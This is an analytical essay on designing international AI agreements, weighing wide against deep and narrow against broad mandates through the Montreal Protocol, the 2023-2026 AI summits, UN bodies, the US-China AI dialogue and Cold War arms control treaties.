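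*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) recommended starting with the states most willing to cooperate and admitting others later. Suppose five states would accept safety tests lasting at most six, five, four, two and one months respectively. If all five negotiate a common standard and each can veto it, they will settle on one month. If the three most willing states start first, they can agree on four months and admit the others only once they accept that standard. Membership grows more slowly, but newcomers can't weaken the terms before they join.

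Starting with only a few parties also has drawbacks. Oye points out that having fewer parties usually means smaller gains from cooperation, and that outsiders may try to undermine an arrangement that harms them. In the 1930s, Britain responded to its shrinking share of world trade by securing preferential access to its empire and trying to break up other countries' preferential deals. If an AI agreement denied outsiders access to chips or markets, they could respond by forming a rival group instead of applying to join.

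In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), Michael Gilligan argued that the trade-off between wide membership and demanding terms comes from assuming that every member must adopt the same policy. If the five states can promise different testing periods, the reluctant ones can accept one or two months without reducing what the others do, so adding them increases the total amount of testing.

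Letting members make different commitments works less well if developers can relocate. Developers who face six months of required testing might move to a member state that requires only one month, and the stricter states might then lower their own standards. This risk is smaller if every state applies its rules to all models sold in its market, wherever the developer is based.

### The Montreal Protocol

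The Montreal Protocol, which changed states' behavior even though every state eventually joined, combined several of these methods. It could enter into force only after ratification by at least 11 states that accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals. Members banned imports of these chemicals from countries outside the protocol, so countries that stayed out lost customers as well as suppliers.

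Developing countries with low consumption also got ten extra years to meet the targets. In 1990, the parties created a fund to pay developing countries' additional costs of complying, and China and India joined the agreement within two years. When Russia couldn't stop producing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the 1996 deadline, other governments helped pay to close its CFC factories.

The payoffs were unusually favourable. Barrett argued that the benefits of a ban so far exceeded its cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. In his model, such a country has an *a* above *c* and no reason to free-ride. The difficulty was persuading poorer countries to join, which payments addressed, and stopping production from moving to countries outside the agreement, which trade restrictions addressed.

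The trade threat, the payments, the small number of producers and the low cost of substitutes all favored cooperation on ozone, and we can't tell from one example how much each mattered. The ozone case therefore doesn't show that reciprocity alone can keep nearly 200 states in an agreement.

Universal membership didn't prevent every breach, either. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) found that emissions of the banned chemical had been rising since about 2012. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) traced at least 40% to 60% of the rise to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. Scientists needed years to find the source even though they could detect the chemical in the air from outside the country, and a secret training run leaves no comparable trace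 in the atmosphere.

### Which AI goods a few states can supply

For AI, the number of states that can affect the result often matters more than the number that sign. A few leading states can supply safety research, evaluation methods and warnings about security flaws to everyone. If an evaluation method costs a state 1 unit to develop and the state's own benefit is 1.2 units, it will develop the method without a treaty. An agreement is still useful for sharing the method, but other states can't ruin it by staying out.

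Testing frontier models is similar as long as only a few states have companies that build them. If three states host all the frontier developers, tests in those three protect the whole world. The other states would be free-riding in Barrett's sense, but their absence wouldn't make the tests less effective. Bringing them in could still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as fairness or access to their incident reports.

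A single outsider can do much more damage to an agreement that tries to deny something to others. Oye contrasts trade deals, which two countries can make alone, with embargoes, where one supplier can give the target what all the others withhold. In the early 1980s, a Japanese and a Norwegian company broke CoCom's rules by selling the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. Controls on AI chips have the same weakness if another supplier can make a close substitute. A ban on releasing a dangerous model has it too, because one developer could publish the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone could copy them.

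Limits on training lie between these cases. If most leading states hold back, the world may gain time even if one doesn't, but the state that continues also gains a lead. If each member's restraint gives an outsider with frontier developers an extra 0.1 in Barrett's example, the penalty needed to bring that outsider in rises from 0.95 with three members to 2.55 with nineteen. Under the Montreal Protocol, the pressure on outsiders grew as others joined. In an AI race, the reward for staying out could grow as well, so trade penalties would have to increase faster than the reward.

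*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) argues that AI is harder to govern than nuclear weapons were in eight ways, including verification and the ease of entering the field. This preliminary working paper assumes that each party gains by racing whatever the others do. It also repeats the argument that the temptation to defect grows with the number of players because each player benefits less from its own restraint. This argument holds when the players divide a fixed benefit, but not when each gets the same benefit from every contribution.

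If the cost of building a dangerous model falls, more states will be able to build one, and a ban will need the cooperation of all of them. An agreement among three states could then fail even if all three complied.

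## AI talks from 2023 to 2026 as agendas and membership grew

Governments have widened their AI talks in two ways since 2023. A series of summits, followed by two new UN bodies, brought in more countries and subjects. The United States and China kept some of their talks bilateral, but held them alongside negotiations on tariffs, minerals and chips. Most of what these talks produced is voluntary and requires little of any government.

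### Four summits

The British government held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to discuss severe risks from frontier models. Each later host chose a broader agenda.

| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | Main subjects | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Severe risks from frontier AI | Nobody who attended |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Safety, innovation, inclusion | China |
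| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | Public-interest AI, jobs, culture, energy, trust, governance | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations | Development, skills, access to AI, science, energy, safety | No leading AI power |

At Bletchley, governments agreed to identify shared risks and develop their own policies on them, but did not agree on what those policies should contain. They also backed a scientific report on AI safety led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The most specific commitment came from a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, which agreed with leading AI companies that governments should take part in testing new models before and after release. China endorsed the main declaration but was not part of this group.

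In Seoul, ministers promised to work towards shared thresholds for severe risk. China attended their session but didn't sign their statement, and doesn't appear to have publicly explained why. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, went further than the ministers. Each promised to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. The companies had until the Paris summit to publish. About a dozen had such policies by the spring of 2025, and those that didn't faced no penalty.

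The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris statement, for different reasons. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The United States objected to the whole direction of the talks, and its vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry. The summit's most specific result was a foundation for public-interest AI, which started with about $400 million.

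The United States, Britain and China all endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. It mainly listed voluntary projects, such as a charter on spreading access to AI and a shared collection of tools for making AI trustworthy. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, rejected global governance of AI altogether at the same summit. The United States could take that position and still endorse the declaration because it imposed no obligations.

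The summits fit the idea that wide membership goes with undemanding terms, but they are poor evidence that adding members weakened the terms. The 29 signatories at Bletchley had not accepted any real restraint either, so later summits had little to dilute. The share of the agenda that dealt with severe risks did shrink, from nearly all of it at Bletchley to one theme among several in New Delhi. Smaller groups within the summits made the more demanding promises on testing and intolerable risk, which is consistent with Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's advice to start with the most willing.

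The form of these texts also limits how well reciprocity can enforce them. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) uses a classic definition of multilateralism as coordination among three or more states under general principles of conduct. Such principles apply to every member alike, so if a government ignores the principle that AI should be safe, no other government has a specific concession to withdraw in response.

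### Every country, but no military AI

The UN talks began with a complaint about membership. A UN advisory body reported in 2024 that governments, companies and other organisations had adopted hundreds of guides, frameworks and sets of principles for AI. But according to Natorski, only a few states took an active and continuous part in the most important international work on AI governance.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create two bodies, neither of which can bind governments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and report on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting open to all 193 member states. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first session for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027.

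Countries agreed on the panel until the Assembly had to appoint its members. In February 2026, 117 countries voted for the proposed list, while the United States and Paraguay voted against it. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel went ahead anyway, because it depends more on experts than on any one government's consent. A body that allocated computing power or inspected laboratories could not have ignored the United States, which has the most computing power and the most laboratories.

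The Assembly also left military AI out of both bodies' mandates, so the UN took in the most parties but omitted one of the hardest issues. Governments discuss autonomous weapons separately under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where Natorski notes that they have struggled to agree. If the General Assembly had added that dispute to the Dialogue, it might have failed to create the Dialogue. The narrower mandate plausibly made wide membership possible, although nobody can observe what would have happened with a broader one.

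Companies and civil-society groups take part in many of these forums, but Natorski argues that states still make the decisive choices about the agenda, terms and implementation. A change of government in one country can therefore matter more to an AI forum than dozens of new members.

### A binding treaty with many exemptions

The main exception to voluntary commitments is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its members negotiated the convention with the EU and eleven other countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel but not China.

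The convention opened for signature in September 2024 with ten signatories, including the United States, Britain and the EU. By the end of 2025 it had more than 15. But signatories are not bound until they ratify, and the convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. It had not reached that number by the end of 2025.

Parties to the convention will have to assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights and democracy, and give people a way to seek redress. However, the convention does not cover national defence, and parties may exempt activities that protect national security. They may also either apply the convention's rules directly to private companies or deal with them by other means. Governments will report on their progress to a conference of the parties, which cannot fine or exclude them.

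Binding law therefore brought a narrower membership than New Delhi's and slower progress, still without much depth. The convention exempts the activities in which governments would be most tempted to cheat. These exemptions should help it last, but they also make its survival little evidence of whether states would keep a promise that limited their own military or intelligence use of AI.

### Two parties and a growing list of issues

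American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but their governments did not hold a second round of AI talks before Biden left office in January 2025. Under Donald Trump, the two governments instead added AI to a trade negotiation already under way.

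That negotiation grew out of the 2025 tariff war, in which duties reached 145%, according to Africanews' *China pushes back against US plans for new tariffs* (2026). Trump and Xi agreed to a truce that October, with the United States lowering some tariffs and China suspending new export controls on rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, the two presidents agreed to create a joint Trade Council, according to UA.News' *China and US hold first agricultural trade talks*. American officials call it the Board of Trade.

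AI formally joined the agenda of the US-China trade talks in September. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that the dialogue was part of the eighth round of trade consultations, which also covered tariff cuts, councils for trade and investment, and an extension of the truce. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the AI dialogue.

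Xi then visited Washington, where the two sides agreed to meet again on AI in November and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Both steps appear in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, and in the White House statement covered by Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz pointed out that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

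The governments also promised in September to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. The larger economic stakes were in trade. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the May and September meetings also produced a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods and extended the truce to 10 January 2027.

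AI therefore required smaller concessions than most other items on a long list. Neither government had to stop training a model, open a laboratory to outsiders or sell a chip to hold a dialogue. The reported AI terms also didn't depend on chip sales, although chips are the most obvious thing the United States could offer in exchange for Chinese safety commitments.

Shortly before the November summit, Bessent described a somewhat fuller plan. Through the dialogue, the two countries would share methods for testing AI systems and set up a direct line for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that they would go on competing.

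### The chip rule and the Shenzhen summit

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting China's remote access to advanced chips. American export controls already stopped Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips, but these companies could still rent computing power from data centres in third countries. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that the administration also increased its scrutiny of processor exports to several countries.

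The Commerce Department issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. Bessent, who was in charge of AI cooperation with China, therefore also headed a department that had just drafted a restriction on China's AI industry. He and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose department had also helped draft the latest curbs, sat beside Trump at the summit.

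China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, Global Times (2026) reported. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the matter. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China could also retaliate by not renewing its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which was due to expire later that month. Electronics and weapons makers use all three.

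The summit still went ahead warmly. Xi met Trump at the airport on 18 November, an honour he had not given any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. After talks the next day, the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

The promise on AI was weaker than some headlines suggested. In the version of the Chinese readout (the government's official account of the meeting) that Global Times printed, Xi made a proposal, saying that the two countries *should* strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The Straits Times, relying on the readout, described both sides as pledging greater cooperation on AI. The action plan does appear as something both sides agreed to.

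The American side had not published its own account of the summit when the first reports came out, but Bessent gave a partial one in a television interview on 20 November. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military actions autonomously. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained which actions would count as major or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

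The same visit showed that the governments could put a promise in writing when they wanted to. Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that a nuclear war must never be fought, and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. With a spoken understanding about military AI, each side can much more easily deny later that it promised anything, which also makes a breach hard to define.

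### What happened after the summit

At a press conference on 20 November, Trump said the United States and China could work together on AI safeguards. He also signalled that limits on advanced chips would stay, and said "Whoever wins SI wins". Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes a Chinese professor, Cui Fan, who thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its lead.

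*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that China and the United States had confirmed their AI dialogue for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade mechanism. Three days before, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. It is not clear whether the meeting took place.

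Other talks continued, and the new working group on farm trade held its first meeting in Beijing on 23 and 24 November. On 25 November, China's foreign ministry responded to reports that Washington was planning new tariffs on several major trading partners, including China, the EU, Japan and South Korea. The ministry called for consultation and announced no retaliation, Africanews reported.

The tone was harsher a week later. On 30 November, three American government bodies warned companies about the risks of doing business in China. China's commerce ministry replied the next day with a list of complaints, including the two-week-old chip rule on remote access to computing power and American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* presents the ministry's case at length.

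Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, a few weeks before the truce ends on 10 January. They had not announced a start date for the $30 billion of tariff cuts by the end of the Shenzhen summit. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China needed to negotiate "night and day" before Miami to stop further export controls, and to hold off on restricting rare earths again.

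A new Congress also takes office in January, after Republican losses in the midterm elections. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press for stricter controls on advanced chips. If Beijing thinks Congress will tighten them whatever China does, it has less reason to make concessions to Trump in December.

### Insulated, linked or too shallow to suspend

Xi's support for AI cooperation three days after the new rule does not show that the AI talks were insulated from the chip dispute. To show that, the AI talks would have had to continue while the dispute disrupted the rest of the relationship, and it disrupted very little in the days around the summit. The truce held and the trade groups kept meeting. American and Chinese officers discussed safety at sea in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks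 in Shanghai* (2026).

The institutional arrangements offer more evidence of linkage. Bessent and He lead the AI dialogue, officials prepare it under the trade mechanism, and the September meeting took place during trade consultations. Sharing a forum isn't linkage in itself, however. China would have linked the issues if it had threatened to leave the AI dialogue unless the United States dropped the chip rule, but the reports of its threat mention only countermeasures in general, not the dialogue.

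Suspending the dialogue would also have been a weak punishment. Suppose the dialogue is worth 0.1 a year to each government, the chip rule is worth 3 to the United States and the truce is worth 5 to each government. Washington would lose only 0.1 if the dialogue ended, far too little to make it withdraw the rule. It would lose enough if the truce ended, but Beijing would lose 5 as well, too much for the threat to be worthwhile. Garcia Herrero's advice to hold off on rare earths is consistent with avoiding that loss.

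But China has suspended shallow talks before, so shallowness doesn't fully explain November. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled the same kind of maritime safety meeting that took place in Shanghai in 2026, and suspended talks on climate change and drugs. In July 2024, it suspended arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. These talks also required little of either side, so China could show anger by stopping them without losing much.

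China has usually answered chip controls by restricting exports in return rather than by suspending talks, a response it has kept for disputes over Taiwan. When the Biden administration tightened chip controls in December 2024, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day. In October 2025, it expanded its rare-earth controls soon after Washington extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. These responses resemble the specific reciprocity that Keohane described.

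Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest a better explanation of what happened in November 2026. The AI dialogue survived the chip rule partly because China could respond more suitably through minerals, and partly because Xi wanted to keep both the truce and his relationship with Trump. Neither reason has much to do with the dialogue itself, so a crisis over Taiwan could end it quickly even if both governments still found it useful.

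American leverage may also be shrinking. Washington could in principle offer chips in exchange for testing or disclosure, as in the earlier example of linkage. But the H200, the most advanced Nvidia processor that Chinese buyers can get under an export licence, has drawn few orders. Bessent attributed this to China's efforts to develop its own chips, and Trump acknowledged that China would develop them if the United States refused to sell. China would give up less for chips it wants less, and each restriction that Washington imposes for other reasons leaves it with less to withhold later.

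### Why survival is weak evidence

These talks don't isolate the effect of adding parties or issues, because too much else changed at the same time. The United States signed at Bletchley and Seoul under Biden and refused in Paris three weeks after Trump took office, so the change of president explains its refusal at least as well as the longer agenda does. Britain also changed government between Seoul and Paris. Each host chose its own agenda and guest list, and AI systems became much more capable between summits.

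The governments that drafted these texts also wanted as many signatures as possible, and they could get more by asking for less. A long list of signatories may therefore show that the drafters chose terms many governments would accept. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom found the same problem with high rates of treaty compliance, which can result from treaties that ask for little.

When an agreement places no burden on its parties, its survival is only weak evidence that it is stable, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that a stable dialogue has a 95% chance of surviving a serious dispute and an unstable one has a 90% chance, because neither side would gain much by ending it. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should be only 51% confident that the dialogue is stable after it survives. Now suppose that the agreement is a burdensome limit on training, and that an unstable version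 has only a 30% chance of surviving while a stable one still has a 95% chance. Its survival should raise that person's confidence to 76%. The dialogue would have to survive 22 disputes to justify the same confidence.

The end of the trade truce could be a harder test than the chip rule was. If the truce lapses in January and tariffs rise again while the AI dialogue continues, the case that the dialogue is insulated from trade disputes will be stronger. If both stop together, that will be some evidence that they are linked, though the two governments might have lost interest in both for the same reason. If the governments renew the truce, as they did in September, the question will remain open.

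## The case for narrower mandates and the case against

Governments can narrow an AI agreement by including fewer issues, admitting fewer parties, covering fewer systems or imposing weaker duties. Suppose a proposed treaty would make twenty states test their advanced models, block the release of any that fail, and sell one another chips. Governments could narrow it by dropping the chip sales, admitting only the three states that host frontier developers, exempting all but the largest models, or letting developers release models that fail their tests.

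An agreement can be narrow in one of these respects and wide or demanding in another.

| Agreement | Issue | Parties | What it covers | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet hotline, 1963 | Crisis communication | 2 | One link between heads of government | Keep the link working |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear testing | 3 at first, later over 100 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Stop completely |
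| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Nuclear arsenals | 2 | Land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Destroy them all |
| UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, 1992 | Climate change | Nearly every state | Most greenhouse gases | Mostly general promises |

People who favour narrow agreements argue that fewer interests can block them, breaches are easier to define, disputes spread less, and an early success builds trust for later steps. The Cold War provides evidence on all four claims.

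### Getting past the opponents

By 1962, general disarmament talks had stalled many times because conventional and nuclear weapons were entangled, according to the German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. The superpowers then picked out communication as a subject they could agree on. During the Cuban missile crisis that October, some messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had taken many hours to arrive. The United States proposed a direct line in December, the Soviet Union accepted in April, and they signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) in June. But an earlier attempt in 1958 had failed, according to Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020). The subject was just as narrow then, so the crisis must have mattered too.

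A ban on nuclear tests took much longer. From 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to agree on a ban covering every test. Because seismic instruments couldn't always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, the Americans wanted inspectors on Soviet soil. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) recounts that the United States started at 20 inspections a year and eventually considered as few as five, while Khrushchev would accept no more than three. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to continue testing, and their opposition could have defeated a treaty in the Senate.

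In July 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to leave underground tests out of their nuclear test ban, so they no longer needed inspectors. The American and British negotiators also declined to link the ban to a non-aggression pact that the Soviets wanted. They finished in three weeks. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the resulting Limited Test Ban Treaty on condition that underground testing continued and monitoring improved, and the Senate then approved it 80 to 19.

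Narrowing this treaty overcame opposition, but only by exempting what opponents most wanted to protect. Governments did the same when they kept military AI out of the new UN bodies. This works less well when the dropped issue also had supporters, like the manufacturers in Davis's study who lobbied for farm trade deals.

### Defining a breach

The test ban also supports the claim that breaches of a narrow agreement are easier to define and detect. In 1958, experts from both sides concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests of one kiloton or more, but only 90% of underground tests of five kilotons or more.

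But parties can disagree about what an exemption covers. The treaty permitted underground explosions unless they spread radioactive debris outside the country that conducted them. The National Security Archive (2013) reported that both superpowers' tests sometimes leaked gases and particles across borders, yet both governments escaped public criticism over these possible breaches. They kept the treaty going partly by not insisting on its exact terms.

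A clear limit does not guarantee compliance either. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty let its parties convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. Two American conversions came to nearly 36,000 tons, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%, according to *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about.

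Choosing what to regulate can matter more than regulating less. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were from three to over thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which inspectors can see in port. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks reduced cargo space and raised costs. Inspectors could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Visible equipment and a credible penalty both helped improve compliance without weakening the requirement. An AI agreement could similarly regulate chips, which inspectors can count, instead of how carefully a developer runs its tests.

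### Keeping disputes apart

Separate agreements keep one false alarm from suspending a whole package, but a narrow mandate can't stop governments from reacting to events outside it. By the spring of 1960, the test-ban negotiators had settled most of a partial ban and had yet to agree on the number of inspections and the length of a moratorium on small underground tests. On 1 May, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Spy flights had never been on the agenda, but the incident ended the chance of a deal at that month's Paris summit. Similarly, in January 1980, President Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on SALT II, a treaty on strategic weapons, because the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan.

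The hotline did survive these crises, and when Miller wrote in 2020, it had operated continuously since 1963. During the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, Washington and Moscow exchanged twenty messages over it while they arranged a ceasefire. But the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, also used it to threaten military action, and President Johnson responded by moving the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. In 1971, Henry Kissinger, then the US national security adviser, used it to pressure Moscow during the war between India and Pakistan.

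None of this breached the agreement, which doesn't regulate what leaders say over the line or require them to use it. Neither side would gain much by cutting the link, and each might need it badly one day. The hotline's long life is therefore good evidence that two rivals can maintain a shared facility through a crisis, but little evidence of whether they would keep to a limit on their weapons. The same distinction applies to the planned US–China channel for AI incidents.

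### Whether one success leads to another

The superpowers signed the test ban less than seven weeks after the hotline agreement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, and the first limits on strategic arms in 1972. This sequence fits the idea that small agreements build trust. But the Cuban missile crisis had given both governments a reason to want the hotline and the test ban, so the hotline agreement may not have caused the test ban.

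The hotline did develop. A 1971 agreement added satellite links, and a companion agreement specified some situations in which the two countries would use it to warn each other, such as missile launches that might look like an attack. The two sides later added fax, then email. Other countries copied the idea, including India and Pakistan in 2004.

Progress on testing was slower. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests by the two superpowers to 150 kilotons, as *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* explains, which still allowed explosions about ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. In 1988, several non-nuclear states proposed extending the 1963 ban to all environments, but the United States strongly opposed the proposal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT)*. Governments agreed on a complete ban in 1996, but it has never entered into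 force.

A partial agreement may reduce the pressure for a complete one. Radioactive fallout had done much to turn the public against nuclear testing in the 1950s, and moving tests underground, as the 1963 treaty required, removed most of it. Someone who wanted to end all testing could therefore regret the treaty. But the governments had failed for five years to agree on a complete ban, so the likely alternative in 1963 was no ban.

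### Where the restrained activity went

After 1963, the superpowers tested underground instead. About 800 of the roughly 1,000 US nuclear tests were underground, most of them after the treaty. Burr and Montford conclude that the ban contributed to the arms race by making underground tests routine. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the ban did little to limit the arms race but helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

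Whether this displacement defeats an agreement depends on what the agreement is for. Let *d* be the share of the restrained activity that moves somewhere the agreement doesn't cover, and *h* the harm it does there as a fraction of the harm it did before. The agreement then removes a share of the original harm equal to

1 − dh.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of tests move underground. If an underground test releases 5% as much fallout as an atmospheric one, the ban removes about 96% of the fallout. If an underground test is 80% as useful for developing weapons, the ban slows weapons development by only 28%. The treaty could then succeed as a public health measure and largely fail as arms control. If *dh* were above 1, the ban would do more harm than good.

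An AI agreement could have a similarly mixed effect. If it restricted only publicly released models, developers might keep their most capable models for internal use. That response would reduce misuse by outsiders but not the risk that a developer loses control of its own system.

France and China stayed out of the test ban and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. No country has tested in the atmosphere since. Ploughshares' *Keeping Nuclear Testing Underground for 50 Years* credits the treaty with creating an international norm, and notes that even North Korea, which never signed, had tested only underground. The absence of two important countries therefore didn't ruin the ban, partly because their tests added much less fallout than the superpowers' would have.

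The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) shifted the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union from missile launchers to warheads. The Interim Agreement of 1972 froze the number of launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles for five years and limited missile submarines, but it didn't limit warheads. A missile carrying three warheads counted the same as a missile carrying one, and both countries put multiple warheads on more of their missiles. The agreement expired in 1977, but both governments said they would continue to observe its limits. The United States abandoned them in 1986.

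The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union lasted thirty years, from 1972 to 2002. It allowed each country only two sites for defences against strategic missiles, and from 1974 only one. Its subject was narrow but its limits were strict, since neither country could defend its whole territory. It survived a major breach by the Soviet Union, which admitted in 1989 that its radar station near Krasnoyarsk was illegal. Each side had reason to keep the treaty because better defences on one side would have pushed the other to build more missiles. The United States gave notice and withdrew in 2002, when it wanted defences against smaller states such as North Korea. Those states were not parties to the treaty, so the United States got nothing in return for remaining vulnerable to them.

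### How little a lasting agreement may ask

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom explain their objection to compliance rates with a story about school orchestras. A school board member who wants to cut the music budget attends concerts in two districts, one of which has reduced rehearsals by 75%. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals don't matter. But the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have chosen easier music, just as states can choose easier treaties.

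They also built a model of two countries that could cut tariffs from 100%. A cut of 5% needs only a threat to retaliate for two periods, while the deepest cut they can sustain, about 37%, needs a threat to retaliate permanently, because the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of cooperating as the cuts deepen. Weakening duties therefore makes an agreement easier to keep, but the parties gain less from it.

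On this measure, SALT I was shallow. The Interim Agreement froze land-based launchers when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. SALT II, which never entered into force, would have allowed each side's total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%. In the Mediterranean, governments reached consensus on a pollution plan by removing any meaningful restrictions on dumping, and pollution increased.

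The main counterexamples are the INF Treaty and START I. START I cut strategic delivery vehicles by about 30% and warheads by 40% without provisions for punishing breaches. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom reply that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so nobody knows how many weapons the two sides would have kept without a treaty. This objection is reasonable for START I, signed five months before the Soviet Union dissolved, but weaker for the INF Treaty, signed in 1987. If any deep agreement can be attributed to a change of leadership, the theory becomes hard to disprove.

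Their measure of depth also works better for agreements that restrain states than for those that create shared facilities. Neither superpower had to change its military plans for the hotline, so the agreement had little depth by that measure, but it could still have been valuable if it helped prevent a war. A shallow agreement is mainly a problem when governments present it as if it had restrained them.

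### Why harder problems may need wider agreements

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *Rational Design*, take nearly the opposite view to those who favour narrow mandates. They conjecture that states include more issues in an agreement when enforcement is difficult or when they face a severe distribution problem, meaning they disagree over which deal to make because gains and losses fall unevenly. Linking issues can deter cheating in the first case and compensate the losers in the second.

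To see what narrowing can remove, suppose a treaty covers model testing, reports on AI incidents and access to computing power, and has these yearly effects on two states.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | +4 | −2 |
| Incident reports | +1 | +1 |
| Access to computing power | −1 | +3 |
| Whole treaty | +4 | +2 |

Removing the issues that cause disagreement can leave a treaty that covers only what was never in dispute. Without access to computing power, B would lose 1 a year, so it would refuse the treaty. If negotiators then also dropped testing, both states would accept what remained, but their combined gain would fall from 6 to 2.

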